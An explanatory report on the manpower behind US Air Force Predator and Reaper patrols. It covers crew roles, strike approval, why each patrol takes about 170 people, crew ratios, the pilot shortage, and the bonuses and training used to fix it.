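# The manpower demands of remotely piloted aircraft and the pressure to give each operator more aircraft

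## What a remotely piloted patrol is and who runs it

A remotely piloted aircraft is one that a crew flies from the ground. The US Air Force has relied on two armed types: the MQ-1 Predator, which it retired in 2018, and the larger MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan that carries cameras, radar, missiles and guided bombs. The Predator began as an unarmed scout. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine, 2022), a survey for the US Congress, dates its first missile launch to February 2001. Both types fly slowly and stay up for most of a day, so commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan used them to watch a single house or road for hours, and sometimes to strike what they found there.

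A remotely piloted patrol keeps one aircraft in the air over an area 24 hours a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* reports that each Predator or Reaper patrol takes about 170 people, all of them on the ground. The Air Force has often been short of pilots, and commanders have asked for more patrols than it could fly. It could respond by letting software do more of the work or by giving each operator more aircraft. The worry is that either change would leave less human attention behind each use of lethal force, even if the rules on human control stayed the same. Whether that would happen depends on what the people behind each patrol do.

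### One Reaper through a day

Until 2025, two crews, usually on different continents, shared a normal combat flight. The Air Force calls this arrangement remote split operations. Clausen, in *Flying the RPA mission*, an account by an airman in the public affairs office at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, follows one flight from takeoff to landing. (RPA is the service's abbreviation for remotely piloted aircraft.)

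The work starts well before takeoff. A squadron receives an order from the combatant commander, who commands US forces in a region. An intelligence analyst briefs the crew on possible targets, the armed groups in the area and the terrain. Forecasters check the weather, which is more of a problem for these aircraft than for a fighter or an airliner. According to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, people from five of the more than 30 Air Force career fields that support the patrols have worked on the flight by this point.

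A launch and recovery crew near the runway then takes the aircraft up. This crew uses a direct radio link, which works only while the ground antenna has a clear line to the aircraft. Satellite signals arrive late, which is why, according to Munguia in *SLR*, crews take off and land by hand over the local link. A late correction does little harm at high altitude but can wreck the aircraft a few feet above a runway. After the climb, the launch crew passes control by satellite to a second crew in the United States, the mission control element, which flies the rest of the mission.

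The second crew's cockpit is a ground control station. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rise of the Reaper* describes a trailer in which pilot and sensor operator sit side by side, the pilot on the left with a stick, a throttle, a keyboard and a bank of screens. Their duties differ:

- The pilot, in most cases an officer, controls the aircraft and commands the mission.
- The sensor operator, an enlisted airman, steers the cameras and guides the weapons onto the target.
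- The mission intelligence coordinator passes the other two what intelligence staff know about terrain, weather and threats as it changes.

Official descriptions differ on whether the coordinator is part of the crew. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) includes one "when required", while the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts a crew of two in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020).

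More people follow the flight from other buildings. Imagery analysts in the Air Force's "distributed ground system" watch the same live video. An air operations center decides where the aircraft goes and what it does there, and can change both in mid-flight. A separate operations center at the crew's wing supports the crew, checking whether the next shift is ready and whether the weather will stay good.

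The aircraft stays up longer than one crew can work, so crews change over in the control station while it circles. At the end of the sortie, another aircraft takes over the watch. The crew on duty flies the first aircraft back toward the base and returns control to the launch crew for landing.

Splitting the job this way let the Air Force commit more of its Predators to combat. When it sent whole units overseas in rotation, it could commit only about 30 percent. With crews flying from home by satellite, the share rose to 85 percent, according to *Predator Combat Air Patrols Double in One Year* (2008), a release from DVIDS, the military's news service. Remote split operations therefore nearly tripled the combat flying that the same force could sustain, and reduced the number of Americans in the war zone. They also turned combat into shift work at bases in the United States, without the natural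 end that a deployment has.

### Who can approve a strike

The crew needs authorization to fire. Creech Air Force Base's *Cleared hot* describes the steps for a strike in support of troops on the ground. The pilot reports a valid target to the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), the service member who directs aircraft for the ground force. The JTAC takes it to the ground force commander, who works with a specialist who estimates the likely harm to civilians and nearby property, and with a military lawyer who checks the strike against the law of armed conflict. If both are satisfied, the commander seeks approval from the first one-star general up the chain of command. Once the commander has authorized the strike, the crew receives clearance to engage. Air Force Reserve Command adds that the crew chooses the weapon.

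The level of approval needed for a strike has varied with the war and the target. Outside declared war zones, for example, Obama-era presidential guidance required "near certainty" that the target had been correctly identified and that no non-combatant would be hurt, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The guidance also left the president free to act outside it.

The pilot is the only person in the Creech procedure who sits in the control station. A pilot flying two aircraft would still have to go through the same lawyer and the same general. But the lawyer and the general base their judgments on what the crew and the analysts report, and the quality of that report depends on how closely somebody was watching.

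### Flying, interpreting and deciding

A remotely piloted patrol needs people to fly the aircraft, interpret what its sensors show and decide whether to use force. Flying means keeping the aircraft in the air, on station and clear of other traffic. Interpreting the sensor data includes working out whether a man by a truck is loading explosives or water. The three tasks need different skills, and reducing the work in one may not reduce it in the others. For example, a better autopilot makes flying easier but doesn't help interpret the sensor data.

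These tasks are not divided neatly among three people. The pilot both flies and takes part in the decision to strike. The sensor operator points the camera and is usually also the first to interpret the picture. Many early sensor operators had been imagery analysts. Colonel John Montgomery, a former vice commander of the Creech wing, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *The Indispensable Weapon* (2010) that they could still do that work but also needed motor skills and a wider awareness of the situation.

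A strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021 shows why the tasks need separating. A Reaper killed at least 10 Afghans, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for an imminent terrorist threat. He had been driving colleagues to and from work and loading canisters of water. Nothing in the account by Hoehn and colleagues suggests a fault in the flying. The Air Force's inspector general blamed "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" in the reading of the surveillance video, and the general in charge of the region said there had been no time to establish a pattern of life, meaning the ordinary routine of a place and its people. Clausen says analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun on a zoomed-in image. Perhaps they often can, but in Kabul they had the harder problem of working out what an ordinary-looking man was doing, and a sharper image would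 not necessarily have settled it.

### Controlling an aircraft and supervising one

Software has taken over more of flying than of any other task, and a human can control the aircraft in two ways. Under direct control, the pilot continuously steers by hand, so nobody is flying the aircraft if the pilot looks away. Under supervisory control, a computer makes the moment-by-moment corrections while the human sets a goal, such as a route or a landing, monitors the computer, and steps in if something goes wrong.

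Descriptions of the Reaper disagree about which of these applies. According to The National Interest's *Revolutionary Leap*, a human still controls every turn, climb, descent and change of speed. General Atomics, the manufacturer, lists the aircraft as "Remotely piloted or fully autonomous". Much of the disagreement is about what counts as control. A pilot who types in a new heading for the autopilot to follow has ordered the turn without flying it by hand. "Fully autonomous" on a manufacturer's data sheet describes what the flight computer can do, and is not evidence that the Air Force lets a Reaper run its own missions, let alone choose its own targets.

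The change is easiest to see in takeoff and landing. The Air Force has moved to a system in which the autopilot handles both, under a crew that may be thousands of miles away. The satellite delay matters much less when the autopilot makes the fine corrections on board. Munguia notes that the crew still supervises everything in the air and on the ground and can intervene at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* likewise reports that the system needs a human crew for safety. O'Shea's *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* reports that the squadron at Creech that taught manual launch and recovery flew its last such sorties on May 22, 2025. By January 2026, Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) described a crew in the United States running the entire mission by satellite and did not mention a launch crew.

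The new system reduces the number of people needed near the runway. Deployments that used to need about 55 maintainers, along with control stations and antennas, needed 10 maintainers in exercises. The system also removes the need for crews whose whole job overseas was to "just take off and land", as retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell told Nieberg (2026) in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*. But the Air Force retrained the Creech squadron for full combat missions around the clock instead of shrinking it, and the director of operations told O'Shea that "we got a lot bigger". This is only one squadron, and some of its people came from others, so its growth is weak evidence about total staffing, though it does show that automating a task and cutting staff are separate decisions.

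The pilot and sensor operator still handled only one aircraft. Supervisory control could in principle let them handle a second, because people who only have to check on an aircraft from time to time have attention to spare, which direct control does not allow. But supervisory control reduces only the work of flying, and somebody still has to interpret the video that a Reaper sends back while on autopilot.

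### What counts as a patrol

The Air Force counts its output in patrols, which it also calls combat air patrols (CAPs), orbits or combat lines. GAO defines a combat line as the ability to keep an aircraft flying over a region nearly continuously for 24 hours, including travel to and from the target area. A patrol can therefore provide somewhat less than 24 hours over the target area.

A patrol also takes more than one aircraft. Suppose a Predator, which cruised at about 84 miles an hour and could stay up for 22 hours, had to watch a town 300 miles from its base. Travel there and back would take about seven hours and leave 15 over the town, so a second Predator would have to arrive before the first one left. Others would be under repair or waiting as spares. The Air Force's usual figure was four aircraft for each patrol. Air Combat Command's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)*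 defines a complete Predator system as four aircraft with a control station, a satellite link and about 55 deployed people. In the surge of 2008, though, the service flew 24 patrols with 76 Predators, or about three each. The Reaper is faster and can stay up for 27 hours on a surveillance flight, although carrying weapons shortens that.

The Air Force flew five Predator and Reaper patrols in 2004 and 38 by mid-December 2009, 31 of them with Predators. (Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a total of 39, which includes a Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft.) Defense Secretary Robert Gates set a target of 65, which the service reached a few years later, according to the magazine. Even then, a Pentagon official said, the service could fill at most 66 percent of commanders' requests. The number of patrols had fallen to 60 by 2015. It was 56 in May 2026, Air Force Times (2026) reported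 from a Senate hearing.

The fleet has shrunk much faster than the number of patrols. Creech's fact sheet listed 280 Reapers in 2020. *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) gives figures of 231 in October 2024, 165 a year later and 135 in May 2026, by which time Iran had shot down many of them. Yet the Air Force told senators that it was still flying all 56 patrols, or 2.4 aircraft for each, including any used for training. Staffing depends on the number of patrols, so losing half the aircraft has barely reduced the need for crews and analysts. The Pentagon now wants to replace the Reaper with cheaper armed drones that can swarm their targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A swarm puts many aircraft over one place at once, and the Air Force could hardly find a pilot and a sensor operator for each.

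## Why one unmanned patrol takes about 170 people

Only about 26 of the roughly 170 people behind a Predator or Reaper patrol are pilots or sensor operators. The others repair the aircraft, interpret the video, maintain the ground equipment or command the people who do this work. Published totals range from "over 150" to more than 200, mainly because sources differ on which people they count as part of the patrol.

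### Where the people work

*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, published in 2021 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counts 59 people in launch and recovery, near the runway, and 49 in mission control. These 108 people handle the aircraft, and the total includes no intelligence analysts. A 2015 graphic from The Guardian, *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, adds exploitation, the work of interpreting what the sensors collect and passing it on.

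| Place | CSIS | The Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery | 59: 3 pilots, 3 sensor operators, 53 others, mostly maintainers | 63: 4 pilots, 4 sensor operators, 55 maintainers |
| Mission control | 49: 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 29 others | 54: 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 10 mission coordinators, 16 leaders, 8 maintainers |
| Exploitation | Not counted | 95: 30 on the video crew, 12 in signals intelligence, 16 in weapons and tactics, 14 maintainers, 23 leaders |
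| Total | 108 | 212 |

Maintainers near the runway are the biggest group in both counts. They look after about four aircraft and must work where the aircraft land, even if the pilot is elsewhere. Command staff are harder to identify in the official totals, but The Guardian's figures include 39 leaders, nearly three times the number of pilots.

### Why the totals differ

The Air Force said it needed 168 people to keep a Predator in the air for 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). Subtracting the 108 people in the CSIS count leaves about 60 for exploitation. The Guardian counts 95 people in exploitation, which accounts for most of the gap between its total and the Air Force's. Those 95 include 23 leaders and 16 weapons and tactics specialists, and without these two groups the Guardian's total falls to 173. The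 Air Force may have left these groups out because they serve many patrols at once, though neither source explains how it decided whom to include.

The lowest figure comes from Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, then head of Air Force Special Operations Command. In September 2023 he told reporters that one Reaper patrol took "over 150 personnel", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He was arguing for a new way of operating the aircraft and gave no breakdown. His figure is compatible with 170, so it is not evidence that staffing had fallen. Just Security, a forum on national security law, gives a range of 160 to 180, which also includes 170.

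The high-altitude Global Hawk needs more people. Major Richard Johnson, an Air Force spokesman, put the number at around 260 per patrol, including some 160 imagery analysts, in the same Air & Space Forces Magazine item that gave 170 for the Predator and Reaper. Without the analysts, a Global Hawk patrol takes about 100 people, close to the 108 that CSIS counted for the smaller aircraft. Johnson warned against comparing the totals directly, because a Global Hawk collects far more information that people have to turn into usable intelligence. The Los Angeles Times gives a total of 300 for the Global Hawk, and Just Security gives 300 to 500 per mission. Neither provides a breakdown, but the most likely reason for the higher totals is a different count of analysts.

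The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, found in 2010 that analysts and maintainers together made up 70 percent of the manning, and it expected exploitation to grow. Later figures are close to the board's. Maintainers are more than half of the 108 people in CSIS's count, and together with the roughly 60 people in exploitation they make up just under 70 percent of the official total. The Los Angeles Times reported that, by the end of 2011, the Air Force was planning for growth by training about 2,000 more intelligence analysts and had converted seven Air National Guard squadrons into intelligence units to help with drone video.

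Pilots and sensor operators make up about 15 percent of the total. Giving each crew more aircraft can reduce that share, but it does not by itself reduce the number of people in the other 85 percent.

### Why endurance takes more people

Lieutenant Colonel Rob Perrin, a navigator who volunteered to retrain as a Predator pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie". The crew's working hours limit how long a crewed aircraft can fly, but Predator crews change over in mid-flight, so a single flight needs several crews. Air Force Reserve Command describes the same rotation in every career field that supports a patrol.

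The arithmetic of shifts explains much of the total. There are 168 hours in a week, so filling one chair around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before leave, illness or training. If everyone on a patrol worked such a week, 170 people would put only about 40 on duty at any moment, spread over at least three sites. (The Air Force assigns about ten pilots to one pilot's seat, well above the minimum, because crews also need rest and limits on their time at the controls.)

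Analysts need shifts for the same reason. They can study a photograph the next morning, but video of a house that troops are about to enter is most useful if someone watches it live. In 2015 US drones and surveillance planes gathered 1,100 hours of video a day, equivalent to about 46 cameras running nonstop, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars* (2015). Analysts spent most of their time on long-term surveillance, and uneventful footage takes just as long to watch.

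Split into shifts, the 30-person video crew described by The Guardian would provide about seven people at a time. The Los Angeles Times describes a team of that size, a lead analyst and six others, watching a convoy in Afghanistan in February 2010. Four more people watched from the Predator's control station in Nevada. The team reported children in the vehicles and later changed the description to "adolescents". An Army captain called in an airstrike, which killed at least 15 Afghans in what turned out to be a civilian convoy. A large staff makes close attention possible but doesn't guarantee that people will interpret the video correctly, or that a warning will reach the person deciding whether to strike.

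### Comparing drones with crewed aircraft

The Los Angeles Times compared the Predator's 168 people with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 168 people keep an aircraft up for 24 hours, while an F-16 mission normally lasts a few hours. Multiplying the F-16's figure by the number of missions in a day would overstate the number of people needed, because the same mechanics can prepare more than one flight.

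A fairer source is the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021), which counts military personnel the same way for each type of aircraft. The count includes people in the squadron, people in units that support it, and a share of overhead such as recruiting and basic training. Because squadrons vary in size, the office scales them all to 12 aircraft, according to its *Interactive Force Structure Tool*.

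By the budget office's count, a Reaper squadron takes 1,020 people, or 85 per aircraft. A squadron of single-seat F-16 fighters takes 1,260, or 105 per aircraft, and a squadron of B-1B bombers takes 4,790, or about 400 per aircraft. A patrol usually uses four Reapers, so by this count it takes 340 people. That is twice the Air Force's total, because the budget office also counts recruiters, trainers and other staff.

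The per-aircraft figure also goes out of date quickly. The budget office assumed 275 Reapers, about twice as many as remained in May 2026. Since staffing depends on the number of patrols rather than the number of aircraft, the number of people per remaining Reaper is probably much higher than the office's figure.

Hours in the air make a better measure for surveillance. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, also from 2021, found that drones flew about twice as many hours a year as crewed surveillance aircraft because each flight lasted longer. The nearest crewed equivalent with published staffing is the Navy's maritime patrol squadron, which flies the P-8, a converted airliner, or the older P-3. The 2016 edition of the budget office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* lists 1,890 people for such a squadron. The table combines these staffing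 figures with flying hours. The Reaper's hours come from CSIS, and those for the other two come from budget office figures quoted in Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021).

| Aircraft | Military personnel per aircraft | Flying hours per aircraft per year | Personnel per 1,000 flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | 85 | about 1,500 (peak) | about 57 |
| Global Hawk | 133 | 945 | about 141 |
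| P-3 or P-8 | 158 | 589 (projected, P-8) | about 267 |

The last column is a rough calculation that favors the drones, because the Reaper's hours are from its busiest period and the P-8 fleet has flown more than projected. CSIS also notes that the budget office's figures leave out civilians, contractors and exploitation. Adding The Guardian's figure of 95 exploitation staff for every four Reapers would raise the Reaper's figure from 57 to about 73, but the drone would still take far fewer people per hour aloft than the P-8.

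Removing the crew is only part of the reason. A simple aircraft that flies often needs relatively few people per flying hour, whether or not its pilot is on board. The Reaper is a small propeller aircraft, while the crewed aircraft that Defense Daily lists from the budget office's comparison include airliner-sized radar and eavesdropping planes. The RC-26, a small crewed turboprop, cost roughly $5,000 or less per flying hour, about the same as the Predator and Reaper. The MC-12, another small crewed surveillance aircraft, flew more than 1,500 hours a year for a few years when demand was high, according to CSIS.

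Drones compare far better on the number of people put at risk in the air. By the budget office's figures, the military employs about 105 people for each F-16, which usually carries one person, and 158 for each maritime patrol aircraft, such as the P-8, which carries about nine. A Reaper carries nobody. That matters because drones crash or get shot down more often. The military lost Global Hawks at a rate of 23 per million flying hours between 1994 and 2019, and by 2019 the Navy had not lost a P-8. Aviation Week's *The U.S. Air Force Wants Safety Through Numbers For MQ-9 Replacement* reported that the Air Force lost dozens of Reapers in Iran in 2026. Commanders might never have sent a slow crewed aircraft into the same airspace, so the losses do not translate directly into lives saved. Some patrols also put people in danger on the ground, since launch and recovery traditionally required about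 60 people at a base near the fighting.

### How much of the total comes from removing the pilot

Many of the 170 people would be needed for any aircraft doing the same job. CSIS argues that the same camera, flown for the same hours with a pilot on board, would produce the same video and need the same analysts. The manufacturer, General Atomics, helped pay for the CSIS study and benefits from a low estimate of what its aircraft require, but the argument is sound. It also applies to most of the maintainers, because a crewed aircraft needs working engines, cameras and weapons too.

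Taking the pilot out of the aircraft adds fairly few people. Flying by satellite with manual landings required a separate launch crew, and the control stations need their own technicians. In The Guardian's breakdown, that would be the eight pilots and sensor operators near the runway and perhaps the eight maintainers at mission control, or 16 people out of 212. The figure of 170 is therefore closer to the number of people needed to watch one place all day and all night than to the number added by taking the pilot out of the aircraft.

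But removing the pilot did make that much surveillance practical, and commanders used all they could get. The Global Hawk added to the flying done by the U-2, a crewed spy plane that also flies at high altitude, rather than replacing it. CSIS found that U-2s continued to fly 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year between 2010 and 2017, while Global Hawk hours rose to more than 32,000. Predators and Reapers together flew 385,000 hours in 2017, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft. Analysts are needed because of the video, much of which exists because the aircraft can stay up longer than a crew could. If the Air Force needed fewer people for each patrol, it could easily end up flying more patrols with the same number of people.

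### What automatic takeoff and landing has removed

Automatic takeoff and landing removes the need for the extra pilots and sensor operators that remote flying had required near the runway. CSIS predicted this saving in 2021, when the Army was already using such a system on its own version of the Predator. The saving is six people per patrol in the CSIS count and eight in The Guardian's, or about 4 percent of the total. Some of the work has moved to maintainers and mission crews. Maintainers now start the aircraft with a portable control station and hand it to the remote crew, according to Munguia. Mission crews have had to learn to launch and land, which most Reaper crews in 2023 had never done.

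The drop from about 55 deployed maintainers to 10 comes from exercises. In one in July 2023, 10 maintainers supported two Reapers in North Dakota for about ten days. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they borrowed towing tractors and other equipment from the host base, and that two avionics technicians had trained to do inspections and engine runs that crew chiefs normally do. Cross-training and borrowed equipment therefore produced part of the reduction. Keeping four aircraft flying day and night for months requires much more maintenance, which an autopilot cannot do.

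These figures allow only a wide estimate. Removing only the launch crews would cut a patrol of 170 people to about 164. If a long campaign also needed only 10 maintainers, as the exercise did, the total would fall to about 120. The newest published total, Bauernfeind's "over 150", dates from September 2023, nearly two years before the launch and recovery squadron at Creech flew its last manual sorties.

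## The crew ratio and the US Air Force pilot shortage

Pilots and sensor operators are a small minority of the people needed for a patrol, but for more than a decade the US Air Force could not find enough of them. It uses the crew ratio to calculate how many it needs. As commanders asked for more patrols, the Air Force let the actual ratio fall well below its own standard, and only later cut the number of patrols.

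### What the crew ratio measures

The crew ratio is the number of crews the Air Force assigns to each patrol. At a ratio of 10:1, ten pilots take turns in one pilot's seat and ten sensor operators take turns in the seat beside it. Dividing the 168 hours in a week by the crew ratio gives the weekly hours each person must spend in the seat.

| Crew ratio | Weekly hours in the seat per pilot | The same, with a fifth of the pilots away |
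|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 16.8 | 21.0 |
| 8.5:1 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| 8:1 | 21.0 | 26.3 |
| 7:1 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| 6:1 | 28.0 | 35.0 |

The last column assumes, for illustration, that one pilot in five is on leave, ill or on a course in any given week. Each pilot's hours rise by a larger percentage than the ratio falls. Going from ten crews to seven, for example, removes 30 percent of the pilots and adds 43 percent to the hours of those who remain.

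With eight-hour shifts, a pilot flies about twice a week at a crew ratio of 10:1 and three or four times a week at 6:1. Pilots also attend briefings, train, evaluate one another and do the squadron's paperwork. In surveys by the Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, published in 2011 and 2013, more than 57 percent of the people in these squadrons reported working over 50 hours a week.

A low crew ratio and a high number of aircraft per operator are easy to confuse because both save pilots. At 7:1, a pilot and a sensor operator still sit at the controls of every aircraft, but each crew flies more often and has less time for everything else. If each crew flew two aircraft at once, ten crews could cover two patrols without working longer hours, but each aircraft would get only part of a crew's attention.

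### A standard that left work out

The Air Force first chose a crew ratio of 10:1 based on squadron commanders' experience. The Office of the Secretary of Defense was concerned that this was too high, so in 2008 the Air Force Manpower Agency studied Predator squadrons and recommended 9:1, but the service kept 10:1. According to GAO's *Air Force* (2014), an audit of how the service managed its drone pilots, 10:1 was probably too low.

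The agency had counted the work of flying missions but not the work of launching and recovering aircraft, evaluating flight safety or providing the commander's support staff. It acknowledged that its deadline had kept it from measuring various tasks. The Air Force then applied the same ratio to Reaper squadrons, which the agency had not studied, because it considered their needs similar. By the time of the audit, headquarters officials agreed that the ratio should probably rise, but they told GAO that updating it had not been a top priority.

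The crew ratio also accounts for less than half of the pilots the Air Force said it needed. Sixty-five patrols at 10:1 take 650 pilots, while the service estimated its total requirement at 1,600 to 1,650. The larger figure includes commanders, instructors and headquarters staff, and the service planned to increase staff posts for drone pilots from 111 in 2013 to 300 by 2023. GAO reported in 2019 that the Air Force had, the year before, identified 513 of 2,783 non-operational staff posts that lacked adequate justification for requiring an aviator. The size of any pilot shortage therefore depends partly on which posts the service reserves for pilots.

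### How thin the crews became

The number of patrols rose from 15 in fiscal 2007 to 50 in fiscal 2011, toward a requirement of 65 by fiscal 2013. Commanders wanted many of these patrols sooner than planned, and the Air Force told its squadrons to surge three times in 2008 alone. It mobilized pilots from the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve. It also extended the tours of pilots on loan from crewed aircraft, and then stopped letting them leave. Some stayed for more than six years in assignments that normally last three or four.

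Air Force documents show crew ratios ranging from 7:1 to 8.5:1, and officials told GAO that they had at times dropped to 6:1. The service was therefore usually missing 15 to 30 percent of the crews that its own 10:1 standard required for each patrol, and at worst 40 percent. Each remaining pilot had to spend 18 to 43 percent more time at the controls than at 10:1, and at worst 67 percent more.

GAO does not date the low points, but they may well have come early in the expansion. In 2008 the Air Force had about 400 drone pilots for 28 patrols, or 14 per patrol. By the end of 2013 it had 1,366 pilots for 65 patrols, or 21 per patrol. These figures are higher than the crew ratio because they include instructors and staff. The number of pilots per patrol had risen, so hiring was catching up, but the Air Force still had only about 85 percent of the 1,600 pilots it needed.

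The Air Force had never set a minimum crew ratio, although it had warned in an instruction that too low a ratio would reduce combat capability and harm flight safety. Officials said they had tried to refuse some requests for patrols because the crews were already stretched. The Joint Staff, which settles such disputes between regional commanders and the services, overrode some of those refusals. In fiscal 2012 the Air Force held the number of patrols at 57 for a while to rebuild its training squadrons and raise crew ratios, but growth resumed the next year.

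Training suffered most visibly. In fiscal 2013, one unit flew about 19,600 hours of combat and about 940 hours of training. In May 2015, GAO reported that both the Army and the Air Force were struggling to ensure that drone pilots completed their required training. Only 35 percent of the Air Force pilots in its sample had finished the training for all their missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The sample came from seven units, so the percentage may not hold for the whole force. Still, it suggests that with a low crew ratio, the Air Force kept its aircraft crewed, but many of the crew members had not trained for everything they might have to do.

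### Losing pilots and failing to replace them

For its 2014 audit, GAO held ten focus groups at three bases, most with six to nine pilots. Pilots in eight groups called the work rewarding. Pilots in eight groups also described long hours, and those in seven said constantly changing shifts disrupted their sleep and family time. Seven groups said keeping pilots was, or would become, a problem.

The groups do not represent all drone pilots, and participants often contradicted one another. Eight groups mentioned staff shortages, but two included pilots who thought staffing was adequate. Their accounts of working hours, however, match the Air Force's own surveys. The researchers who ran those surveys said that raising the crew ratio would be the most effective way to reduce pilots' stress. The shortage was partly self-perpetuating, because having too few pilots meant longer hours, which gave pilots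 a reason to leave.

Replacing them was also difficult. The Air Force recruited 110 new drone pilots in fiscal 2013 against a goal of 179. Officials blamed poor understanding of the job, much of which was classified, and some described a stigma against flying from the ground. Drone pilots had also won promotion at below-average rates on 20 of the 24 promotion boards since 2006. The Air Force said this was partly because squadron commanders told to give up a pilot for drone duty generally sent a weaker one.

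### Cutting patrols from 65 to 60

By 2015 the Air Force had cut its patrols to 60, though demand had not fallen. In March 2016 General Herbert Carlisle, then head of Air Combat Command, told senators there was "an insatiable demand" for these aircraft. GAO lists the reduction among the steps the service took to lighten crews' workload and keep its pilots. The Secretary of Defense directs the number of patrols, so the Air Force could not have made the cut on its own.

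Cutting patrols from 65 to 60 helped only a little. If the Air Force had eight crews for each of 65 patrols, or 520 in all, the cut would have raised the ratio to 8.7 crews per patrol and reduced a pilot's weekly time at the controls from 21 hours to 19.4. To get back to ten crews per patrol by cutting patrols alone, the service would have had to go down to 52.

When crews ran short, the Air Force first ran its squadrons 15 to 30 percent below its own standard, and sometimes further below, while the number of patrols kept growing. It later cut patrols by 8 percent. Flying less is a real alternative to giving each crew more aircraft, but the Air Force turned to it late and used it sparingly.

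According to later updates to GAO's *Air Force*, the Air Force also set the minimum crew ratio it had lacked, adopting 10:1, formerly the optimum, on November 30, 2015. In spring 2017 it included this minimum in a new manpower standard that also counted the support staff needed to run a squadron. The minimum was not absolute, since the Pentagon had told GAO when it agreed to the idea in 2014 that the Secretary of Defense would keep the ability "to manage risk depending on the situation".

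### Paying people to stay

In fiscal 2016 the Air Force offered drone pilots a bonus of up to $25,000 a year to extend their service, and later that year it raised the maximum to $35,000. Congress also authorized incentive pay of up to $1,000 a month. GAO found that about 55 percent of eligible pilots took the bonus in fiscal 2016, 64 percent in 2017, and 60 percent in both 2018 and 2019.

In an established career field, the Air Force would regard a bonus acceptance rate of 60 to 65 percent as healthy. But its requirement for drone pilots grew by about 74 percent between fiscal 2015 and 2019, and officials admitted that even hitting the target would leave them short. In fiscal 2019, 53 percent of pilots trained only on drones, the group the Air Force most needed to keep, accepted the bonus, compared with 75 percent of those who had come from crewed aircraft. Retention was probably higher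 than these rates suggest, because some pilots stay without taking the bonus, which commits them to further years of service. It is also unclear how many of those who signed would have stayed anyway.

The evidence that extra pay improved retention is somewhat better for sensor operators. They began receiving special duty pay in November 2017 and became eligible for reenlistment bonuses in October 2018. The share reenlisting after a first term rose from 42 percent in fiscal 2017 to 56 percent in 2018, and then to 64 percent in the first months of fiscal 2019. The timing suggests that the money helped, although only about 100 people a year were deciding whether to reenlist. Senior sensor operators told GAO that the sums were too small to affect their choice. Contractors were offering experienced operators more than $100,000 a year.

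### Training more crews

In 2015 Air Force leaders drew up the Get Well Plan to fill every instructor post at the pilot school and every combat pilot post. By March 2017 the training squadrons at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, the largest Reaper school, had filled 137 of their 147 posts for pilot instructors. But in September 2019 they had only 110 pilot instructors, and the number of sensor operator instructors had fallen from a peak of 128 to 82, with 141 posts to fill.

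The school needed more posts than that in any case, because the Air Force had calculated the number for a course of 49 training days, and the course had since grown to 83. In July 2019 contractors were providing 53 percent of the instruction and active-duty instructors 27 percent. The remaining 20 percent was not taught. In June 2019 the general in charge had ordered changes that shortened the course by suspending about 15 percent of the training. Of 25 new instructors due to arrive for the session beginning that August, 17 had never been an instructor or evaluator in an operational squadron.

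Recruiting improved but still fell short. Between fiscal 2015 and 2019, the Air Force met its annual intake target for pilots only once, though it averaged 95 percent of the target. It never met the target for sensor operators, averaging 88 percent.

The number of active-duty Predator and Reaper pilots, excluding students, nevertheless rose 45 percent, from 908 in August 2015 to 1,320 in September 2019. Funded pilot posts rose from 1,168 to 1,652 over the same period, so the shortfall of pilots narrowed only from 22 percent to 20 percent. The shortfall of sensor operators widened, from less than 10 percent in fiscal 2016 to 28 percent in September 2019, when the Air Force had 919 people for 1,277 posts. Each crew needs one pilot and one sensor operator, so by then the shortage of sensor operators probably limited the number of crews more than the shortage of pilots did.

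A 20 percent gap does not necessarily mean that the crew ratio had dropped back to 8:1. Much of the growth in requirements was for additional squadrons that would let crews take breaks from combat, and unfilled posts in those planned squadrons do not make crews on patrol work longer.

### Finding other people to fly

The remedy with the largest lasting effect was training pilots only for drones, which began before the worst of the shortage. Until 2009 every Air Force drone pilot had come from crewed aircraft. Nuzzi's *18X hits major milestone*, an Air Force account of the career field, dates the decision to change this to 2009 and the first regular class to 2010. The Air Force spent about $65,000 on each drone pilot's undergraduate training, compared with an average of $557,000 on the equivalent phase for a pilot of crewed aircraft.

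In December 2013, only 249 of the 1,366 pilots flying remotely piloted aircraft of all types, or 18 percent, came from the new career field. Six years later it supplied 1,127 of 1,768, or 64 percent. The Air Force came to rely less on temporarily assigned pilots, who made up 42 percent of the force in 2013 and filled 37 percent of pilot posts in March 2016. By 2024, according to GAO, it had stopped making such assignments. Pilots who cannot go back to fighters can still leave for civilian life, but the Air Force no longer has to replace much of its drone force whenever a tour ends.

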